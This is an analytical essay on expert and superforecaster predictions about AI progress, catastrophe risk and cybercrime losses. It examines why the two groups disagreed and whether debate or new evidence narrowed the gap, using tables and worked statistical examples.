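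More surprisingly, the ratio stays at five until 2100. AI that progressed slowly until 2030 could still become extremely capable by 2060, which might be expected to narrow the gap in risk. The medians imply about one percentage point of extra risk between 2050 and 2100 after slow progress and about five after rapid progress. Forecasters' written reasons may explain this, since both optimists and pessimists thought that speed itself was dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

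The 10% is slightly below the 12% that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100, even though the 2022 forecast did not assume rapid progress. The two groups of experts were chosen very differently, so the lower figure is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

### How much of the difference is due to AI?

The institute says its scenarios only let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe from *any* cause offer a rough check. Forecasters who thought worlds with rapid AI progress were also more dangerous in unrelated ways should expect more catastrophes not caused by AI in those worlds.

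With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5 points for other causes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If the AI risk is 2%, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. This calculation is rough because it combines separate medians, but it gives no sign that the experts expected non-AI risks to be higher with rapid progress.

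It can't rule out a common cause that affects only the danger from AI, such as the light regulation in the earlier example. The boundary between AI and other causes is also unclear. Some panelists argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

### Smaller harms

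The panel thought a much smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035, so their overall chances by then are about 31% and 35%. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

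Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than the experts about harm on this scale. A forecaster could easily consider fifty deaths likely and the deaths of a tenth of humanity almost impossible.

On one of the survey's two political questions, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

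The other question was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median forecast without a scenario was about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more. Forecasters who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

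### Cybercrime losses

The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. These are the median expert's forecasts for later years.

| Reported losses | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that losses in 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Both forecasts imply that growth will slow, from about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025 to about 14% a year with slow progress or 22% with rapid progress. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Even with rapid progress, the experts gave losses of $93 billion or more a one-in-four chance, so they would have considered $87 billion fairly high for that scenario.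 Perhaps they expected better defences, or thought the recent rise was unusual.

The 2026 figures clearly show the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. AI's capabilities in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, yet the two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion. They can reasonably differ because rapid progress by 2030 would make it more likely that AI was already improving quickly in 2026 and that criminals were already making good use of it. The $6 billion is therefore not the amount that a slowdown starting in 2027 would save.

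No one can score these forecasts fairly until the panel votes in December 2030 on which scenario came true, though the FBI's total for 2026 will be available long before then. If the panel chooses the moderate scenario, neither column of forecasts will be scored.

Another approach is to estimate harm step by step from AI's test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts with an estimate of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, based on threat data, past cases and expert review. It then uses results on tests such as Cybench to estimate how much AI would change specific parts of that risk. Experts supplied those estimates for one scenario, with uncertainty ranges, and the researchers also tried using language models to produce estimates in bulk. The results still depend on judgement, but if they turn out wrong, the step that caused the error should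 be easier to find.

### From conditional forecasts to an overall risk

Weighting the scenarios, as with the growth forecasts, turns these conditional risks into an overall one. The weights here are the experts' average answers in LEAP's first survey, from Murphy and colleagues: 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. The institute's post on the ninth survey gives no catastrophe forecast for moderate progress, but it seems reasonable to assume one between the other two. If *m* is the risk by 2050 with moderate progress, the overall risk by 2050 is

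0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × *m* + 0.23 × 5% = 1.43% + 0.49 × *m*

This gives an overall risk of about 1.9% if *m* is 1% and about 3.9% if *m* is 5%. The rapid scenario has less than a quarter of the weight but contributes 1.15 percentage points, between 30% and 60% of the total, so the result depends considerably on its probability. If that probability were 50% and the other two were reduced in proportion, the overall risk would be 3.0% to 4.3%.

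The calculation is only illustrative. The weights are forecasts of how panelists will vote, which many respondents may have confused with probabilities. The weights also date from the summer of 2025, almost a year before the risk forecasts, and the panel's expectations for AI changed in between.

Multiplying an average by a median can also produce a figure that is neither the average nor the median of the experts' overall risk estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of rapid AI progress at 10%, 20% and 60%, and the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30% if it happens and at zero otherwise. Their overall risk estimates are 0.1%, 1% and 18%, with a median of 1% and an average of 6.4%. Multiplying their average chance of rapid progress (30%) by their median risk of catastrophe if it happens (5%) gives 1.5%.

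A better method would be to calculate each panelist's overall risk from that person's own answers and then take the median. Some of the necessary probabilities may already exist, because in its eighth survey the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive. The calculation would also require the panelists' forecasts for moderate progress, which has the largest weight and accounts for the whole range from 1.9% to 3.9%.

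## Why superforecasters expected slower progress than AI specialists

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than the AI specialists did. A good explanation also has to account for the results of LEAP, which has many more experts from more varied fields. There, the gap was small, and superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than the experts did.

### How large the gap was

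Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from LEAP's first three surveys, choosing questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. They found no statistically significant difference on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

These percentages count some questions several times, because panelists often gave three values for each of two or three dates. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions. The 4% is three forecasts, all about new drugs in 2040. Six of the 18 forecasts in the 26% are about driverless ride-hailing.

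Murphy and colleagues measured the gap with *Cliff's delta*, which compares every expert's forecast with every superforecaster's. It is the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher, minus the share in which the superforecaster's is higher. It ranges from 1, if every expert is above every superforecaster, to −1, if the reverse is true, and is 0 if neither group tends to be higher.

| Forecast | Cliff's delta | Chance that a random expert is higher (ties count as half) |
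|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 0.45 | 73% |
| The same, 2030 | 0.37 | 69% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of new US drugs, 2027 | 0.14 | 57% |
| The same, 2030 | 0.04 | 52% |
| The same, 2040 | −0.23 | 39% |
| All 68 forecasts | 0.10 | 55% |

Across all forecasts, the experts' lead over the public was larger, at 0.16. With only 60 superforecasters, a delta has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a gap of 0.10. The groups may therefore have disagreed on some of the 69% of forecasts that showed no significant difference.

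The largest gap that Murphy and colleagues describe is on ride-hailing. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%, below even the public's 12%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. To reach 20% by the end of 2030, it would have to double about every 12 months, compared with about every 15 months to reach 8%. Over six years, that modest difference in growth rate produces the large gap between the forecasts.

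The drug question was an exception, because superforecasters gave the higher forecast. The median superforecaster expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff hardly differed from one another. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on all 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each group is small, so only a delta of about 0.2 or more would be significant, but a wide split between skeptical economists and enthusiastic engineers should still have been visible.

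By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did, including AGI and AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. A fixed habit of expecting slow progress therefore can't fully explain their slower forecasts.

### Past technologies and S-curves

The written reasons only partly show why the groups differed. Murphy and colleagues sort them mainly by whether the forecast was high or low, so their sorting doesn't show which reasons were more common among superforecasters. The growth study is more helpful because superforecasters were the only group in it that cited historical trends more often than any other reason.

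If reliance on history explains the gap, superforecasters' forecasts should fall furthest below the experts' when AI breaks with the past. That fits their forecasts for mathematics in 2022 and their low probabilities of explosive growth. But history can also support fast forecasts. Electricity and personal computers took decades to change the economy, while AI's test scores have risen quickly for years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities built those records by extending such trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

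Superforecasters were cautious partly because the fast view is so extreme. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls default skepticism. People who expect AI to automate its own research and transform the world within a few years are predicting the largest and fastest change in history, and such predictions rarely come true. That is a good reason to start with a low probability of an economic explosion, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will do better on a mathematics test, which could happen without changing much else. Superforecasters may have been too ready to apply the same caution to both.

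A related argument is that progress follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. Many LEAP experts who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath thought the fastest progress was already over. One expert who gave a high forecast used the same curve to argue the opposite, because test scores tend to rise fastest around 50%.

The second argument was better. On the standard S-curve for a score *p* between 0 and 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to

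*p* × (1 − *p*)

At the starting score of 19%, this product is about 0.15. At 50% it is 0.25, so progress should have been expected to speed up by roughly 60%. A plateau was possible only if AI had a ceiling well below a perfect score, and nobody knew of one.

Progress seemed to level off for a while. The best score reached 29% in August 2025 and was still there in early November, but it rose to 40% by the end of the year and 94% by September 2026. Extrapolating along the standard S-curve at the average pace of April to December 2025 would have given only about 68% by September 2026, so even a forecaster who used the curve correctly would have predicted too low a score.

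One superforecaster, forecasting when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, wrote that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI", according to Good Judgment. But superforecasters gave the earliest median date of any group on that question, so this view does not explain their typical forecast. Five months after the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

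### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Many panelists who expected slow progress thought something other than AI's abilities would limit its effects. One expert argued that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it speeds up, just as a hold-up in the Suez Canal would if world shipping grew dramatically. Others thought energy would limit AI, or that engineers would have to adapt driverless cars to each city, down to individual intersections.

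If superforecasters give such obstacles more weight than experts do, the gap should be larger for AI's use and effects than for its abilities. LEAP's results mostly fit this pattern. Murphy and colleagues say superforecasters expected less than experts mainly on questions about driverless trips, AI's electricity use and its impact on society.

In the pilot study by METR and the institute, once participants assumed that AI was better than people at long research projects, superforecasters and AI specialists nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration, but they still disagreed widely about its effects on the physical world.

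Two results are hard to explain by superforecasters expecting slower adoption of AI. In 2022, they underestimated the best scores on a mathematics test by more than the experts did, though those scores don't depend on adoption. They also should have been especially cautious about new drugs, which need years of trials and official approval, but they weren't. Perhaps they thought that by 2040 nearly every drug company would be using AI somewhere in its search for new drugs. That would also explain why the two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were so similar.

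The evidence for the argument about adoption is mixed. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But AI companies' revenue, which depends on people using their products, grew faster than the superforecasters predicted.

The bottleneck argument also has a newer form that is compatible with faster AI research. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) thinks they changed their minds too quickly, as explained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's assessment covered the automation of AI research but did not test whether such automation would lead quickly to superintelligence, which is what people who expect slow progress usually dispute. They argue that outside limits,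 such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, would slow the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything else.

### Distrust of company leaders

Some LEAP experts who expected slower progress than AI company leaders mentioned the leaders' past mistakes. One called the Anthropic chief executive's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud". Another said that Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars for ages. If superforecasters were more suspicious of such promises than the experts were, the gap between the two groups' forecasts should be widest on subjects with a history of hype. The ride-hailing forecasts fit this well.

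Superforecasters and experts gave broadly similar Millennium Prize forecasts, but trust in company leaders seems to have divided the experts among themselves. Experts with high forecasts often trusted the DeepMind chief's January 2025 claim that a solution was a year or a year and a half away. Most experts with low forecasts did not mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as company talk. One instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

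The leaders also disagreed with each other. In December 2024, Musk thought AI would probably surpass any individual human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In August 2025, the head of DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years. Someone who dismissed both predictions as hype would have lost useful information. The DeepMind prediction about the Millennium Prize problem was only about two months too early, though it was wrong about who would solve it, since OpenAI did so first.

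A leader's claim should change a forecast less if the leader often makes such claims when they are false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough is close, and a company head would announce it 90% of the time if it were. If the company head would also announce it 60% of the time when it was not close, the announcement should raise the forecast only to 14%. If that rate were 20%, the forecast should rise to 33%. According to Todd, most of the leaders' predictions came true late, so adding a delay to their claims would have worked better than ignoring them.

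### Technical knowledge and the choice of experts

Superforecasters generally know less about machine learning than AI researchers do, but this may not explain why they expected slower progress. LEAP's computer scientists did not give higher forecasts than its economists and policy staff, which they should have done if technical knowledge led people to expect faster progress. Despite their technical knowledge, the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a median date for solving a famous mathematics problem that was about 28 years too late.

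Following AI news closely may matter more than technical training. AI Digest's volunteers, many of whom had only a few years' experience with AI, forecast most of the 2025 benchmarks well. Someone who mainly followed world politics could easily have missed important AI results in 2022, before ChatGPT, but missing them would have been much harder in 2026. That could help explain why the gap has shrunk. Even in 2022, though, it doesn't explain the whole gap, because at least some participants knew about recent progress and gave it little weight. Hadshar's list of the main arguments written down by the tournament's teams includes the points that this progress was impressive and had been faster than predicted.

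Selection bias may also contribute to the gap. People who think AI will be very important are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it, which would make experts' forecasts higher than those of equally knowledgeable people outside the field. If so, the gap should shrink when organisers recruit more widely. It was much smaller in LEAP than in the 2022 tournament, where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, but the two studies asked different questions. Within LEAP, giving less weight to people with such ties hardly changed the medians. LEAP's economists, many of whom chose their careers for reasons unrelated to AI, also forecast about the same progress as the computer scientists.

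Selection also cannot explain why the experts were more accurate about AI in 2022. People who join a field because they expect it to advance quickly may be right. In climate technology, however, experts expected faster change than superforecasters and were less accurate.

Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title mostly on political questions with deadlines within a year, and many such questions are about changes that usually don't happen. They are also a small community, so they could share blind spots.

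### Is AI an exception to good forecasting practice?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. Every year, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI's system solved one in September.

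Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Part of their case could be that the superforecasters' habits still work on other topics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, credits the success of AI forecasters partly to base rates, the frequencies of comparable past events. AI forecasters are fast enough to support almost every part of a forecast with base rates and detailed analysis, while people have to rely on judgement to save time. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest, which suggests that starting from base rates still works in general.

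The misses on AI are also weaker evidence against the forecasters' method than they appear. Many of them had the same cause, so bad luck on one thing could have led a sound method to produce several bad forecasts, as the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament showed.

The main reply is that superforecasters' predictions about AI were repeatedly too low, in mid-2021, in the 2022 tournament, in LEAP's first survey in summer 2025, and in summer 2026. A shared cause can explain why many forecasts made at the same time were too low, but forecasters who learn from a surprise should be about as likely to be too high as too low the next time. Even if all the questions in each round count as one coin toss, the chance of all four rounds being too low is only one in 16.

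The size of the misses is stronger evidence. In 2021, 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters gave some of the actual results a chance of about 10% or less. Three such surprises in a row would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. Both calculations exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because critics tend to notice the rounds and questions with the worst misses.

Not all forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right". AI Digest's volunteers made errors in both directions in 2025. Still, superforecasters' underestimates since 2021 are hard to dismiss as bad luck.

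AI forecasting systems have made the same mistake as superforecasters, even though they can read far more technical papers than any person and do not belong to the superforecasters' social circle. Neither ignorance nor groupthink is therefore a sufficient explanation. But the systems rely heavily on base rates, and like most superforecasters, they cannot see models that companies have not released. They may also copy human forecasts and market prices, in which case their errors are not independent evidence.

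LEAP's panelists forecast alone, so Good Judgment's complaint about the lack of teamwork applies there too. But in 2022 the superforecasters worked in teams and had several months to revise their forecasts, and they still underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

The exception may not cover all of AI. Nardo reviews a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. It was mostly right about technology, including chatbots that developed into agents and the computing power of the largest training run in 2024, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Kokotajlo expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, has also done well on technology so far, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026.

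Extending a trend works when a quantity has been growing steadily and the causes of that growth continue. It is much less useful for predicting what voters or governments will do. The superforecasters earned their record on political questions, so they may predict how societies respond to AI better than AI specialists do, even if they are worse at predicting AI test scores. There is little evidence on this yet. On one such question in LEAP's ninth survey, the two groups gave the same probability of governments restricting the release of an AI system on safety grounds.

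## Whether discussion or events brought the groups closer

Forecasters who disagree can move closer because they persuade one another or because events change their minds. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters and experts were still far apart on AI risk after four months of structured argument. In 2023, skeptics and worried experts remained almost as far apart as before after eight weeks of paid debate. LEAP's panelists see the news but don't debate. On the first question that LEAP repeated, the gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved in nine months.

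### The Technological Richter Scale

The repeated question was how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040, measured on a scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Silver's description of all ten levels.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
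| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A slightly better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that reaches the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | – |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | The leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
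| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, the printing press |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

As with earthquakes, each level is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below, and higher levels are rarer. LEAP asked for the probability of each level from 5 to 10. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.9. Very different changes in a forecast can raise the expected level by the same amount. This person could raise theirs by 0.2 by moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8, or by moving about 7 points from level 7 to level 10.

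People can also rate the same future differently. Silver places the blockchain in the 7s, while thezvi thinks it deserves a low 6 at best. Thezvi also thinks AI would reach level 8 even if it stopped improving at roughly its 2024 abilities, because people had barely begun to use it. A panelist who shared that view could answer "8" while expecting almost no further progress.

### What changed in nine months

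The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both the first survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. It also reported the change among the public.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
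| *Experts minus superforecasters* | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| *Superforecasters minus public* | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. In 2025, the level superforecasters most often picked as most likely was 7 (technology of the decade), at 38%. By 2026 it was 8 (technology of the century), at 43%. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

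Events are a plausible reason for the rise. For example, AI's best FrontierMath score rose from 29% to 40% in late 2025, between the two surveys. But the public's forecasts hardly changed over the same nine months, so the gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled. Perhaps most of the public didn't hear about such results, or didn't think they mattered much for society.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, who moved by more than a level, 15% of participants went up and 11% went down. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of participants changed their answers greatly. Some of them had probably changed their minds, but others may just have read a vague scale differently the second time.

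The institute's summary gives no margins of error and does not say how many of the 264 were superforecasters, so the margins can only be estimated roughly. If the changes followed a bell curve, the 15% and 11% imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Assuming that 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, the margin of error is about ±0.25 for the superforecasters' average change and ±0.12 for the experts', so both rises are probably real. The margin for the difference between the two changes is about ±0.28, which is larger than the 0.19 by which the gap narrowed. If the groups had really moved equally, a difference of 0.19 or more would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence that both groups came to expect more from AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they moved closer together.

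Other answers also suggest that the gap narrowed. In 2025 the superforecasters tended to expect slower progress than the experts did, but in spring 2026 they gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. The institute had not asked those questions before, so the answers don't show which group changed its views.

### Events or one another's forecasts?

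Panelists can also influence each other without debating. Murphy and colleagues say panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results, which it first did in November 2025. Superforecasters could then see that the experts expected a larger impact. This could explain why the superforecasters moved further, but it can't easily explain why the experts' forecasts rose too, since the superforecasters' lower answers should have pulled them down. LEAP has no comparison group that saw the news but not the published forecasts.

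Following the same people is still much better than surveying new ones each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the move towards earlier dates for human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys, but leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or continuing an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. According to the review, questioning one panel repeatedly may help separate real updating from noise. Some bias can remain, though, because the people who stay on a panel may be the ones who follow AI most closely and so have the most reason to update.

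The result also provides little evidence about whether events would have settled the 2022 dispute. The XPT's largest disagreements were about catastrophe and extinction by 2100, while LEAP's question is about the size of AI's impact by 2040, whether good or bad. A panelist could move from level 7 to level 9 because of new hopes for medicine and still think extinction very unlikely. LEAP's two groups also started fairly close together, unlike the XPT's.

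### Why evidence can work where debate fails

People who start with different assumptions can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose a skeptic gives a claim about AI a 10% chance and a believer gives it 50%. Both then see a result that they agree is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four. The skeptic's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, and the believer's go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%.

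| | Skeptic | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| After evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 | 31% | 80% | 49 |
| After evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 | 92% | 99% | 7 |

Moderate evidence widens the gap here, even though both people respond to it correctly, and only strong evidence narrows it. Two groups can therefore drift apart without either ignoring the facts.

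An argument that someone has already considered should not change their forecast. By the end of the 2023 debate, the skeptics and worried experts could list each other's best arguments, and many had probably known them for years. A new test score, by contrast, gives both groups information they didn't already have.

Debates about 2100 also lack a near-term test. If a forecaster expects AI to score 30% on a mathematics test and it scores 40%, the forecast was wrong. Nothing that happened during eight weeks in 2023 could have refuted a forecast about the end of the century in the same way, so participants could easily keep their views.

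The penalty for holding firm can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's question about AI's impact will never resolve, so panelists can hold firm on it without penalty too. It may matter more that LEAP's panelists revise their answers alone in a private survey, where they can raise a forecast without conceding anything to an opponent.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

A result in probability theory suggests that well-informed debaters should end up agreeing completely. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same probabilities, update them correctly, and have *common knowledge* of each other's current probabilities for the event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different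 evidence and don't reveal it.

In the proof, two people, Nora and Omar, assign probabilities *p* and *q* to an event. Each person's information leaves a set of situations that the person can't tell apart. The smallest collection of situations that is common knowledge between them divides exactly into Nora's sets. Her probability must be *p* in every one of those sets, or *p* would not be common knowledge, so the probability of the event over the whole collection is *p*. The collection also divides exactly into Omar's sets, so by the same reasoning the probability is *q*. Nora and Omar started with the same probabilities, so both calculations must give the same number, and *p* equals *q*.

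Announcing a probability can replace sharing the evidence behind it. For example, Nora and Omar both start at 50%, and each privately sees one independent clue. Nora's clue is three times as likely if the event will happen, so Nora moves to 75%. Omar's is three times as likely if it won't, so Omar moves to 25%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. The clues cancel, and both return to 50%. If both clues had favoured the event, both people would have announced 75% and then moved to 90%, so the forecast they agree on isn't always the average of the ones they announced.

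At least two of the theorem's conditions fail for the AI debates. The two sides did not start with the same probabilities. In 2023, for example, they reasoned from very different historical comparisons. People who start with different probabilities can share all their evidence and still disagree without either side making a mistake.

Participants also lacked the trust that the theorem requires. Omar can infer a clue from Nora's 75% only if he is sure that she reasons well and she knows that he is sure. Some XPT participants thought others were closed-minded or had made little effort. They thought a high or low forecast more likely reflected bias than evidence they hadn't seen. LEAP is even further from the theorem's conditions, because panelists compare their forecasts with published results and don't exchange numbers back and forth.

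### When teams do forecast better

Discussion has a much better record in geopolitics. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the first two years of the tournament that produced the superforecasters. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of everyone's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. The teams were the most accurate, followed by those who saw the crowd's forecasts.

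These are the average Brier scores by when people made their forecasts, for questions open at least a month. The trained and untrained groups are averaged together, and the scores are on the older, doubled scale.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Year 1, teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
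| Year 2, alone | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Year 2, teams | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

In both years, the teams' lead roughly doubled between the first week and the last. This suggests that teams helped partly because members passed on news as it came in, which fits the finding that members who commented more were more accurate. The lead can't be credited to discussion alone, because Mellers and colleagues also trained the teams to share reasons and criticise each other constructively.

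Discussion can also help people estimate simple facts. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of the tallest building, let some of them talk online, and asked again. The estimates became more accurate after discussion. On such a question, one person may know something useful that the others don't.

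Participants in the AI debates had much less of this kind of information to share, because no article could reveal whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The geopolitical questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a team member who found a relevant article could help everyone before the question closed. Leader boards also showed those forecasters how well they were doing. The 2023 groups consisted of two camps chosen for their opposing views, unlike the geopolitical teams.

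The studies also measured different things. Mellers and colleagues showed that teams made people more accurate, but did not show that teams made opponents agree. By their standard, a debate would succeed if it made both sides slightly more accurate, even if they remained equally far apart. Nobody can yet check whether accuracy improved for the forecasts about 2100.

### A study that could separate the two

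A randomised experiment could compare the effects of discussion and new evidence. The organisers would recruit people with opposing views and randomly divide each camp into four groups. The first group would debate with the other camp for a few weeks. The second would receive new AI test results before publication, since nobody can keep participants away from public news. The third would do both, and the fourth neither. Everyone would answer the same questions before and after, without seeing forecasts from outside their own discussions.

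The group that neither debated nor saw the results would show how much answers change without either. If the gap between the camps shrank more than it did in that group, the difference could be attributed to discussion among people who only debated, and to evidence among those who only saw the results. The third group would show whether people learn more from evidence when they have to discuss it with an opponent. Some of the questions should resolve within a year, so the organisers could check whether any answer people converged on was right.

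The institute already runs simpler experiments on its panel. Murphy and colleagues have tested the effects of default values and option order, and they plan to test whether showing panelists their own past accuracy improves their later forecasts.

LEAP probably has too few participants to run the full experiment with a single question. If 50 superforecasters and 214 experts took part, half of each group debated, and answers changed at random as much as they seem to have between 2025 and 2026, the study would reliably detect an effect on the gap between the groups only if it were at least about 0.8 levels. That is more than twice the original gap. Averaging over 16 questions could lower this threshold to about 0.2 levels, but only if a person's random changes on one question were unrelated to those on the others.
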